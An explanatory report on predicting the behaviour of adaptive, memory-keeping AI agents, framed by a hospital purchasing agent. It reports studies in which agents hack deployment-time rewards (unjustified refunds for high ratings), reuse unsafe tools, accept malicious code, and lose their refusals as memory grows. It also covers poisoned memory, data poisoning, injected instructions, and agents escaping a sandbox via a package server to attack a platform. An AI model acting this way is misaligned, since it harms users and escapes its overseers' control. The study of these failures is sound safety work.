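# Predicting the deployment contexts and training data of adaptive AI agents before they act

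## What has to be predicted before an adaptive agent acts?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, running programs or placing orders, with little human supervision. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text and produces text in response to an input. An adaptive agent keeps changing after its release. It may store notes on what has happened or save procedures that worked, or its operator may retrain the network on new material, so its actions can depend on what it encountered months earlier.

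Whoever releases an adaptive agent faces a forecasting problem, because the agent will meet situations that its makers never listed, and by then it will hold data that did not exist when they tested it. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, have worked on parts of this problem, as have software reliability engineers, contract economists, and lawyers who study automated contracting.

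"Adaptive" can mean different things. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define an AI agent as a system that can "adaptively perform complex tasks", use tools and pursue goals with little or no oversight. A system could meet that definition by adjusting its plan during a task, even if it retained nothing afterwards. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, distinguish a stateful agent, which preserves information from one turn to the next, from an adaptive agent, which also updates that information from experience. This updating makes prediction hard because events after release can change the agent itself.

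### A hospital's purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital hands its routine purchasing to an adaptive agent. Wards request gloves, syringes or infusion pumps. The agent looks up past orders, reads suppliers' websites, bargains by message with the suppliers' software agents, and places orders below a spending limit without asking anyone. After each purchase, it records what it paid, whether the delivery came on time and which opening offer worked.

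The hospital is the agent's *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The term comes from law and economics. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative statement of American common law, under which an agency relationship arises when two persons agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Software that makes purchases is not obviously a person that can agree to anything, so "principal" here has the looser economic sense of someone who delegates work.

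Parts of the example already exist. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts, at companies that are still working out how much authority the software should have. Some hospital products have less authority than the purchasing agent in the example. Genesis Automation Healthcare's *Following Its AHRMM26 Debut, Genesis Opens Agentic AI Design Partner Program* (2026) presents an agent that analyses operating-room costs. Jason Smith, the company's president, says it "recommends, simulates, and alerts" and does nothing further unless a healthcare professional takes up its recommendation.

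An agent's *deployment context* is the full situation in which it acts: the task, the user, the tools, the environment and the other agents. Small features of this context can matter a good deal. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists contextual factors behind failures, including a tight budget of money or computing time, access to more tools than the task requires, and information behind a paywall. A purchasing agent that cannot open a supplier's members-only price list may compare the wrong prices even if its reasoning is sound.

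### Weights, persistent state and present input

Chance aside, three things determine what the agent does at a given moment:

action ~ f(weights, persistent state, present input)

The *weights* are the numbers that training set inside the neural network, as of the day of release. The *persistent state* is whatever the agent carries from one task to the next: memories, saved procedures, tools, and any change to the weights since release. The *present input* is what the agent is receiving now, such as a ward's request, the text of a web page or a supplier's latest offer. The sign ~ means that the action is a random draw. Language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so the three ingredients determine the probability of each possible action but not always the action itself.

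A thermostat is easy to predict because its rule, state and input are all simple. Suppose it turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. It follows this fixed rule instead of using learned weights. Its state is whether the heating is on, and its input is a single temperature reading. Its maker can describe in a few lines what it will do in any weather, without having to forecast next winter's weather.

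A language model without memory is a harder case, because nobody can list every text that users may type, and nobody can work out the response to an untried text just by reading the model's billions of weights. However, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) describes language models on their own as stateless, meaning that they keep nothing from one call to the next. The same text therefore yields the same probabilities every time, so a test result for one input stays true unless the supplier changes the weights.

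A hospital's purchasing agent can respond to two identical requests for 500 catheters, made a month apart, with different orders because its stored records have changed. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* divides an agent's long-term memory into episodic memory (past events), semantic memory (facts) and procedural memory (the weights and the agent's own code). The hospital's agent would store a late delivery in April in episodic memory, and the fact that a certain supplier closes every August in semantic memory. A bargaining routine that the agent saved as code would be part of procedural memory.

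*Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an equation in which an agent's output depends on its weights, the current observation, and whatever a search of its memory returns. Memory can therefore change behaviour while the weights stay the same. The search further complicates prediction, because a decision may rest on the five order records it retrieves out of ten thousand, and a differently worded request may retrieve a different five.

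In Chen and colleagues' model, an update rule may write something from an episode into the agent's state, and the next action starts from the altered state. For example, an agent might read in March that a supplier will discontinue a pump in June, and store a note. The note may go unused until a search retrieves it in November, long after the supplier changed its plans and took down the page.

All the data that have shaped the agent by the moment it acts, from its original training to stored memory and current input, are its *decision-time data*. They reach it by several routes, and on the day of release many of them do not exist yet. The hospital's position on that day looks roughly like this:

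| | What the hospital can list | What it cannot list |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's name and version; its scores on published tests | The training texts, unless the developer publishes them; most of what the network learned from them |
| Persistent state | The standing instructions, the tools, the spending limit, the order history that staff load at the start | The notes and routines that the agent will have stored by November |
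| Present input | The wards, the catalogue, the approved suppliers, the usual kinds of request | Next year's web pages, new products, the messages of suppliers' agents |

A forecast has to combine all of these. By the ordinary rule for combining probabilities,

P(action) = Σ P(state, input) × P(action | weights, state, input)

where the sum runs over every pairing of a state and an input that might occur. The factor P(state, input) is a forecast of circumstances. The other factor is knowledge of how the agent responds to them, and without it even a perfect forecast of circumstances gives no forecast of behaviour.

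An invented example shows how much the state can matter. One request in ten is urgent, and the hospital wants to know how often the agent will pay above list price. On urgent requests, the agent pays above list price 90 per cent of the time if its records show a recent late delivery and 20 per cent of the time if they do not. On ordinary requests, it does so 1 per cent of the time either way. Across all requests, the agent therefore pays above list price 2.9 per cent of the time if its records never show a recent late delivery and 9.9 per cent of the time if they always do.

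Now suppose a late delivery is on record for 30 per cent of requests. That gives 5 per cent if urgency and late deliveries are independent, but they aren't, because late deliveries cause shortages. If 80 per cent of the urgent requests arrive while a late delivery is on record, the true figure is 8.5 per cent. The hospital could forecast both the state and the input correctly and still get the behaviour wrong by treating them as independent.

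A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system met in training or testing and those it meets in use. Such a shift can be harmless. When a system fails on inputs, environments or tasks that were absent from its training, Bengio and colleagues call this an out-of-distribution failure. For an adaptive agent, a shift can also arise internally. Even if the wards send the same requests and the suppliers post the same prices for a year, the agent will be working under conditions that nobody tested, because its state has changed.

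### Four kinds of ignorance

The hospital may know that a situation will occur without knowing how often. Wards will sometimes run out of saline, for example, but that could happen twice a year or twice a week. The sum above then includes a term for the shortage, but the term's probability is unknown.

A term can also be absent because nobody thought of it, even though describing it requires no new concept. For example, two departments might run copies of the agent that bid against each other for the last pallet of masks, or a supplier might switch its website from prices per box to prices per item. Bengio and colleagues use "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use, and hospital purchasing is surely one.

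Some situations cannot be described in advance. A hospital buyer in 1985 could not have warned against a web page with hidden text meant to redirect a language model, because neither web pages nor such models existed. Nobody can give a present-day example, because any situation that someone can describe today is at worst one that people have overlooked.

Finally, the hospital may know a situation well without knowing what its own agent will do in it. For example, the hospital can easily imagine a supplier's agent offering 12 per cent off gloves if it buys a year's supply today, but it may not know how its own agent would respond. Testing the agent with this offer would show how it responds with one set of stored records, but not with others.

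Economists have terms for part of this problem. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) distinguishes the problem of finding the right probabilities for known states of the world from unawareness, in which some possible states are missing from a person's thinking. In the strict sense, someone who is unaware doesn't know that anything is missing. That seems too strong for the hospital, whose managers know that their list is incomplete. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models a person in their position. She suspects that her beliefs leave something out but can't correct them, because she doesn't know which possibilities are missing and so can't assign them probabilities. She values an action as a weighted average of its expected value under her current beliefs and a value she assigns to unknown outcomes in general, and the weight can differ from action to action.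 A manager who reasoned this way could be more cautious about a first contract with a new supplier than about another order from a supplier the hospital has used for ten years, without being able to name what might go wrong.

The agent, like its owner, can meet a situation it did not anticipate. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and de Carvalho, 2025) uses "unknown unknown" for a state that a learning agent was never aware of before reaching it. The agent in the paper starts by giving the new state the average value of the states it already covers. The term includes both states that somebody could have described beforehand and states that nobody could. The difference between them matters for the hospital because a longer, more careful list helps against oversights but not against situations for which no words exist yet.

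The suppliers' agents are hard to place because they also adapt. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that modeling such adaptation in advance does not remove the difficulty. Before deployment, nobody can observe what happens when a system operates at scale among others who know it exists, and a forecast of what those others will do can change what they do. If suppliers learn that the hospital expects discounts at the end of each quarter, they can raise their prices a week earlier. The argument is strongest against forecasts of particular moves in a negotiation, and much weaker against a coarse forecast, such as that total spending will stay under a cap that the hospital's bank enforces.

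### Tests, specifications and delegation

According to Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, testers need a system's possible behaviour to be bounded firmly enough for a sample to represent the whole. An agent that chooses its own sources determines part of its input only while it runs. One that retains state becomes a different system to test from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change. Although they write about military systems, both points also apply to the hospital, whose testers examine the agent on release day, before it has stored any experience of the job. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly holds that validation of an agent has to continue while it operates.

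There are similar gaps in the *specification*, which is any statement of how the agent should behave, from a reward function (a formula that scores its actions during training) to a written set of principles. People can write specific rules only for situations they can describe. If the agent is told to minimise the price per item, it may buy three years' supply of a sterile dressing that expires after one year. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification, meaning that the stated objective is an imperfect proxy for what its author intended. Economists study a related problem, the incomplete contract, which is an agreement that does not cover every situation that may arise.

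Prediction matters more when an agent acts in its principal's name. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months from an investment of $100,000. He asks whether the agent may use any platform, when it must come back for consent, whether it may pass work to other agents, and who is liable for harm. The hospital faces smaller versions of these questions, such as whether the agent may accept a contract that renews itself every year, or must ask before it drops a supplier that the hospital has used for a decade. The staff can answer such questions in advance only for the cases they foresee. How much authority they can sensibly delegate depends on how well they can predict what the agent will do in the other cases.

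## Which data shape an agent's behaviour by the time it acts?

The data that shape a hospital agent's order for gloves can span several years. The model's developer collected some of them long before the hospital knew of the agent, and the most recent may have come from a supplier's message a second before the order. These decision-time data reach the agent through eight channels, which differ in who controls them, when they stop changing and how much of them a tester can see.

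| Channel | Who controls it | When it becomes fixed | What a tester can see before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | The model's developer | When training ends | Usually a summary at most, unless the developer publishes the data |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, or a firm that adapts the model | When that round of training ends | Everything, if the tester's own organisation did the work; otherwise little |
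| Instructions and documents in the input | The principal writes the instructions; users, suppliers and websites write much of the rest | At the moment of each action | The standing instructions, but no future documents |
| Retrieved records | Whoever maintains the collection, together with the program that searches it | When a search returns its results | The collection as it stands |
| Stored memories | Mostly the agent, within limits that its operator sets | Never, while the agent can write and delete | The memories it starts with |
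| Saved tools and procedures | The agent, and the authors of any outside code it adopts | Never, while the agent can revise them | The tools it starts with |
| Weight updates after release | The developer or operator, or the agent where it makes its own training data | At each update, until the next | The version under test |
| Messages from other agents | The other agents and their principals | When each message arrives | Messages from those agents as they are today |

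### Training before release

Original training and fine-tuning normally end before release, so every test result already reflects them. A tester can observe their effects without reading the training texts, except those that only unusual inputs bring out.

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task or a style of behaviour. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that contaminating 1 to 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was enough to make models dishonest in other areas. If the firm that sells the hospital its agent had fine-tuned the model on 10,000 past negotiations, 100 to 500 bad ones would make up that share. Nobody can tell from the finished weights which examples were used, so the hospital would have to ask the firm how it chose them.

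### What the agent reads as it works

Text in the current input can do lasting damage even if the agent keeps none of it. Chen and colleagues point out that it can trigger an irreversible action. The principal writes the standing instructions, but a web page or an invoice reaches the network in the same stream of text, so the network has to infer which parts carry authority.

A search program chooses the records an agent retrieves. It typically cuts documents into passages and ranks the passages by how closely they match the task. Chen and colleagues describe how both operations can mislead. Cutting can separate a statement from the context that showed who made it, and ranking can put a source with little authority at the top because its wording fits the task. In the hospital, the agent could retrieve one nurse's old complaint about a supplier without her name or the date, and mistake it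 for the hospital's settled opinion.

The effect of a record also depends on where it appears. Chen and colleagues trace an instruction to choose the fastest option, even at a higher cost, through the parts of an agent. The same wording is a stranger's claim on a web page, becomes a user's preference in long-term memory, and can steer many later tasks in a workflow rule. They therefore separate permission to store a record from permission to act on it. An agent that lacks this separation may spend money because of an instruction on a page it was only supposed to read.

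### Stored memories

The agent writes most of its memories itself, often as summaries, which can leave out important details. AuthMemBench, one of the tests that Chen and colleagues review, varies only who made a claim, keeping the claim and a later task the same. When the agent merges its notes, it can keep the content but lose the source, so that a remark and a standing instruction look alike. Checking the notes one at a time would not be enough either, because experiences that are harmless separately can be harmful when an agent recalls them together, as in EvoBreak, another study in the review.

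*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measures how accumulated memory affects an agent whose weights stay the same. The researchers built a coding agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large model from Alibaba. The agent worked for three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it requests for harmful code from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, first without memory and then with the strategies in its input. In a further run, they told the agent to treat its memories as references and to decide independently.

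| | No memory | After three rounds | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |

Although the strategies came from ordinary repair work, the agent went from refusing almost everything to refusing little more than half. The experiment compares an empty memory with a full one, so part of the drop may come from the amount of coding advice in the input rather than its specific content. The hospital's agent will have a full memory, so the drop is a concern for the hospital whichever explanation is right.

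In a second experiment, on shortcuts, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions, the feedback on those actions and a new request. In one medical case, an agent built on Gemini-2.5-Pro suggested deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, chose the action with the best record even though it went against the interests of the user or the business. Without the histories, none of the seven models tested chose the harmful action.

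The researchers call this deployment-time reward hacking, in which the agent learns during deployment to pursue a sign of success, such as a high rating, at the expense of success itself. The reminder about memories reduced the average rate from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. Because the histories were hand-made, these rates measure how readily a model follows a tempting shortcut, not how often a working agent would come across one.

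In a third experiment, the team let the history grow by itself. A customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its safety held steady and then collapsed at round 60. The logs contained a likely cause: between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unjustified refund and received a high rating. From then on it associated refunds with high ratings. With only ten requests per check, one changed answer moves the rate by ten percentage points, so the exact shape of the curve means little. The explanation in the logs is more informative because it suggests that a single event was enough to cause the collapse. Someone extrapolating from the first 50 rounds would have forecast no change.

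### Saved tools and procedures

An agent can also write a small program, keep it and run it again months later. Shao and colleagues gave agents built on eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as extracting the files from an archive, and gave the agent a chance to write such a program. The second was similar but carried a security risk, such as an archive containing a file path crafted to reach protected parts of the system. The agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 56 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 76 per cent for GPT-4o.

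Averaged over the eight models, the saved tool itself was vulnerable in 34.5 per cent of cases, and in another 31 per cent the agent used a sound tool without the checks that the new task called for. A tester who inspected every saved tool would therefore have missed nearly half of these failures. In one of the researchers' more realistic examples, an agent wrote a tool to find personal details such as names and phone numbers in customer data, and later reused it on medical records. This left in the ages and postcodes, which someone could use to identify the patients.

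Agents are even more vulnerable to code from outside. The same team made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model refused 7.28 per cent of the samples, and GPT-4o refused 0.27 per cent, or one sample. When the researchers explicitly asked for a safety assessment first, the most cautious model's refusal rate rose to 69 per cent, so it still accepted about three in ten malicious samples.

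A procedure can make an agent less safe even if nobody has hidden anything malicious in it. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that searches for better ways to organise an agent's work, to improve a coding agent over 20 rounds on ordinary programming problems. The winning procedure looked harmless, as the agent made three separate attempts and then chose one answer. But refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, and successful attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 per cent. The selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, which can be more dangerous when the request is harmful.

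Liu and colleagues returned to memory and tools in version 1.5 of their report, dated February 2026, which covers thirteen models including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro. They found that reward hacking and the unsafe reuse of tools persisted at levels they call non-negligible, and that safety reminders in the agent's instructions gave only superficial protection. The 2025 study was less critical of reminders and called the one about memories effective, although its results showed only a partial recovery. The two teams overlap, so the later report is not an independent replication.

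Removing a bad influence can be harder than finding it. If an agent has turned a memory into a saved procedure, deleting the memory leaves the procedure in place. Chen and colleagues cite a study, SkillJack, in which planted behaviour could persist in an agent's saved skill after the records behind it were gone. They screened several hundred papers and found little evidence on whether a removed influence stays removed once the agent starts adapting again. If the hospital deletes a misleading note about a supplier, it will also want to know which routines the agent wrote while the note was there.

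### Weight updates and other agents

An agent ordinarily gets new weights only when its developer or operator installs them, but outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a system has new weights or only new notes. In the discussion under the LessWrong post *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025), the pseudonymous writer Gwern inferred that ChatGPT's personalisation feature was retrieving records of other conversations. Users had reported that the system could recall a fact from another conversation either fully or not at all. Gwern reasoned that retraining would have left vaguer traces of many conversations.

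Some experimental systems do retrain themselves. In Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between setting coding problems and solving them, and learns from the results. Shao and colleagues ran this method on two small models for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps. The decline in safety was gradual, unlike the customer-service agent's sudden collapse. Safety could decline even when the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter for harmful examples would not have caught the problem. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

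Messages from other agents arrive as ordinary input, but their influence can outlast the conversation. MAPLE-Guard, by Chen and colleagues, describes how a poisoned note in one agent's private memory can pass into a memory that several agents share, where agents that never interacted with the attacker then act on it. If two of the hospital's departments ran agents with a common store of notes, a deceptive supplier would need to fool only one of the agents to influence both.

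Liu and colleagues monitored OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, an online community where such agents post and read, and cautiously concluded that contact with other agents there may not make them less safe. This finding may not apply to negotiations, where the other side profits from the agent's mistakes.

Data can also reach an agent through a channel that nobody has listed. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chen and colleagues recount that the agents reached the wider internet through a server they were allowed to use for fetching software packages. They note that the incident was not a case of an agent changing its own state. It still shows that a list of channels can already be wrong when it is written.

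### Whether memory changes an agent's aims

Herd argues that memory can change more than an agent's refusal rates. He compares an agent that cannot learn on the job to an office worker with severe amnesia, who needs fresh instructions for every exception. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to add memory. But an agent with memory will store beliefs as well as skills, and beliefs affect what a goal means in practice. For example, an agent with the goal of being helpful and harmless to people might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AI systems. Once it stores that conclusion, the goal applies to them too, even though its wording hasn't changed.

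The hospital could see a mild version of this. Its instructions tell the agent to serve urgent requests first. After some months, the agent records that two wards mark everything as urgent, and it starts to treat their urgent requests as ordinary ones. The instruction hasn't changed, and the new belief may well be true, but the agent now follows a different policy from the one the hospital tested.

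Herd accepts that most learning has no such effect. His evidence from systems in use consists of anecdotes about chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and long conversations between models that drifted towards radical statements. He asked for structured experiments, which he thought researchers could run in text-based environments without waiting for more capable agents. The experiments of Shao and colleagues partly meet this request, but they measured refusals and shortcuts, not how the agents interpreted their goals.

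Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that misaligned values could spread through selection among an agent's notes. If an agent occasionally forms an aim that concerns the distant future, it has a reason to write notes that will influence its later runs. Most other aims give it no such reason, so these notes could accumulate even if the agent very rarely formed such aims at release. Testers could fill a memory with invented notes, but they could not easily reproduce the long history in which some notes survived and others were lost. Redwood Research calls the risk speculative and knew of no clear example.

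One reply to Herd is that the underlying model still determines most of an agent's behaviour. A memory affects behaviour only when the network reads it, and the same network determines what gets written to memory. Herd partly agrees. When a commenter predicted that most current alignment work would fail on agents with memory, he answered that these agents are still built around a language model, so work on the model remains useful but probably isn't enough. Redwood Research adds that the operator can nearly always return the agent to its initial state, since it was not badly misaligned at the start.

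The experiment with hand-written histories offers some evidence on this disagreement. Given the same histories, GPT-5 consistently had the lowest unsafe rate and Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most susceptible, so the model clearly matters. Without the histories, all seven models had an unsafe rate of zero. A test without memory would therefore have found no difference between them and given the hospital no basis for choosing the more robust one. It may still be true that the model determines "most" of the behaviour in everyday tasks, but none of these studies set out to measure that.

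### Data that the agent's own actions create

Some of the data an agent records result from its own earlier choices. If the purchasing agent drops a supplier after one late delivery, it collects no further evidence about that supplier's punctuality. If it habitually accepts the third offer, the suppliers' agents will learn to open with two poor offers. The hospital wants to forecast next year's data so that it can predict the agent's actions, but it would have to predict those actions first to forecast the data.

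Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) formalize this circle mathematically in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, such as its weights, and z for one item of data. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction they come from D(θ), a distribution that depends on which model is in use. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on an item. Retraining then means fitting a new model to the data that the current one brought about:

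θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data drawn from D(θ(now))

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it brings about gives back the same model. Whether repeated retraining settles at such a point depends on three numbers:

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move by one unit, the distribution moves by at most ε units. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
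- β (beta) is the smoothness of the loss. Its slope with respect to the parameters changes by at most β when either the parameters or the data move by one unit.
- γ (gamma) is the strength of the loss's curvature. As the parameters move by one unit, the slope changes by at least γ, so the loss has one well-defined minimum.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. If two models differ by one unit, the data they bring about differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. The slope changes by at least γ per unit of θ, so the minimum moves by at most εβ/γ. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. When ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1 and the distance shrinks towards zero. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a version of the theorem in which the distance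 after t rounds is at most (εβ/γ)^t times the initial distance.

Both outcomes are possible in an invented example. Suppose the hospital's agent forecasts that a box of gloves will cost θ dollars. The suppliers' agents can infer the forecast from its bids, and they charge prices that average 10 + εθ. If the loss is the squared error, (z − θ)², where z is the price charged, the best forecast is the average price, so each retraining sets θ(next) = 10 + εθ(now). The slope of the loss with respect to θ is 2(θ − z). It changes by 2 for each unit of θ or z, so β and γ are both 2 and the threshold γ/β is 1.

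| Forecast after retraining round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.50 | 18.75 | 19.38 | approaches 20 |
| ε = 1.2 | 10 | 22 | 36.40 | 53.68 | 74.42 | grows without limit |

With ε = 0.5, the gap to $20 halves in every round, so the hospital can forecast the eventual price even if no supplier has ever charged it. With ε = 1.2, the forecasts grow without limit. The equation still has a solution, −50, because 10 + 1.2 × (−50) = −50, but no supplier charges a negative price, and each retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from −50 by 1.2.

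All this assumes someone knows ε, which the hospital could estimate only by watching how suppliers respond to several different forecasts. In their own experiment, Perdomo and colleagues used real credit data but simulated how the loan applicants would react, so they did not measure ε on real people.

Retraining can also converge to a model that performs badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the one that performs worst in use, and retraining converges to it when ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable models lie within 2Lε/γ of the best-performing one, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of data. This guarantees that stable models are close to the best one only when 2Lε/γ is small.

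The best-performing model may still be worrying, as a coin-tossing example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. The chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. With the example's parameters μ and ε both set to 0.2, the stable model forecasts heads with probability 75 per cent, and the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The model with the lowest error forecasts 83.3 per cent, but the coin then lands heads only 76.7 per cent of the time. Its average squared error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable model. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it pushes the coin towards heads, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

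Ordinary retraining would not find that model, because each round takes the data as given. But a developer who tried out several models in use and kept the one with the best score could select it without intending to. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike described this kind of danger in 2020 as hidden incentives for "auto-induced distributional shift", a change that a learning system causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They warned that some changes to the way a system learns can lead it to exploit such shifts. A hospital that ran several purchasing agents and kept whichever forecast prices best might end up with the one whose bids had made suppliers' prices predictable but higher.

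The convergence theorem needs all its conditions, and a simple threshold is enough to violate them. Suppose a model forecasts the probability that a supplier will deliver late. When the forecast is one half or more, staff call the supplier, who then delivers on time. Otherwise nobody calls and the delivery is late. A model retrained on only the latest delivery will alternate between forecasting 0 and 1 forever. This example has the same structure as a counterexample in *Performative Prediction*, and real data can jump in the same way. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose forecasts fall below a cutoff receive extra help, and the likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

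Farina and Perdomo avoided this obstacle by using a mixture of models instead of requiring a single stable one. Their learner keeps every model it has used and picks one at random for each prediction. They proved that this mixture becomes stable, however the data respond, if the models come from a *no-regret* method, meaning one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. In the delivery example, retraining on the whole history is such a method. Its forecasts run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and approach 1/2. The deliveries keep alternating between late and punctual, but no fixed forecast would have done noticeably better on them.

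The drawback of this approach is the number of models that the learner has to deploy. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduced that number to roughly d × log(1/δ), where d is the number of parameters and δ is the error that the user will tolerate. They proved that, for high accuracy, no method can do much better in the worst case. That many deployments would be feasible for a price forecaster with five parameters but not for a language model with billions of weights, whose loss also lacks the simple bowl shape (convexity) that the result assumes.

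Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a model produces the same data whenever it is deployed. This assumption fails for an adaptive agent because suppliers remember its past behaviour, so an agent that returned to last year's bidding strategy would meet different offers this year. Farina and Perdomo extend the stability result to data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, and to settings where several learners influence the data at once. Both extensions bring the theory closer to the hospital's situation. However, they guarantee only that the learner will have no reason to regret its choice of models, and don't determine what the resulting data will look like.

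A feedback loop can also occur without retraining. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described loops in which a language model's outputs change the world and the changed world becomes its next input. In their example, an agent tasked with increasing engagement on Twitter could look back at its earlier posts and make them more controversial, which increased both engagement and toxicity. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent, which had persistent memory, entered a similar loop. It granted a refund and received a high rating because of it, and the record of that rating then made another refund more likely.

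## Do impossibility results rule out prediction?

Feedback between an agent and its data makes forecasting hard. Some theorists argue that nobody can predict an advanced AI system, even in principle. They rely mainly on a theorem about computer programs and on an argument about agents more capable than the people watching them. A statistical result about how far test scores carry over to new data raises a related worry. All three limit what can be predicted, but they still allow forecasts that the hospital could use.

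### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved what is now called Rice's theorem: no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property. A property is *behavioural* if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it.

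"Orders from a banned supplier" is such a property. The proof that nobody can write a perfect checker for it uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop (the halting problem).

1. Suppose that a perfect checker exists.
2. Take any program A and any input i. Write a new program T that simulates A on i, discards whatever A produces, and then orders from the banned supplier.
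3. If A stops on i, T goes on to place the order. If A runs forever, T never gets that far.
4. Give the text of T to the checker without running it. The checker's answer reveals whether A stops on i.

The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for any other non-trivial behavioural property, with a program that has the property in place of the order. (If a program that runs forever would itself have the property, the proof uses the opposite property.)

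Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply this reasoning to AI agents. In their model, a language model repeatedly requests that a computer run a program, called a tool, and receives the result before choosing the next one. A run is unsafe if the agent ever requests a program that behaves like a known dangerous one. They construct an agent that runs a harmless tool on its input and requests a dangerous program if the tool finishes. If the harmless tool is, for example, an interpreter that can run any code, no procedure can determine for every input whether this one agent will request the dangerous program. The result also holds if the agent makes random choices, because one can treat the random draws as part of the input.

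They also prove that any program that sorts agents into safe and unsafe must be wrong about some agent. Their counterexample is an agent that runs the program on its own description and does the opposite of what the program predicts.

These proofs apply only to tools that can run without a time limit, whereas operators can stop a tool after a few minutes. Franco and Gershenson find that once context, values and running time are all bounded, safety becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. The obstacle is then computing time, which could still be prohibitive for an agent that reads long documents.

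*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of an AGI is undecidable if the system is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation given enough memory. Rice's theorem does not support this for a single question about a single system. Undecidability means that no single procedure correctly answers every question in an infinite family. If the hospital asks one yes-or-no question about one agent, either a program that always prints "yes" or a program that always prints "no" is correct, and the difficulty is finding out which. Someone may be able to prove the answer for that agent even though no method works for all agents. This objection does not apply to Franco and Gershenson's single agent, but only because their question covers infinitely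 many inputs.

The same paper argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any logical framework rich enough to describe such a system leaves some true statements about the system's safety unprovable. Even if that is true, the statements the hospital cares about need not be among the unprovable ones.

Rice's theorem also allows checkers that err in only one direction. A checker can reject every program it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe. Many programming languages already work this way. Their compilers reject code with mismatched data types, even if it would have run without trouble, so programmers write code that the compiler accepts.

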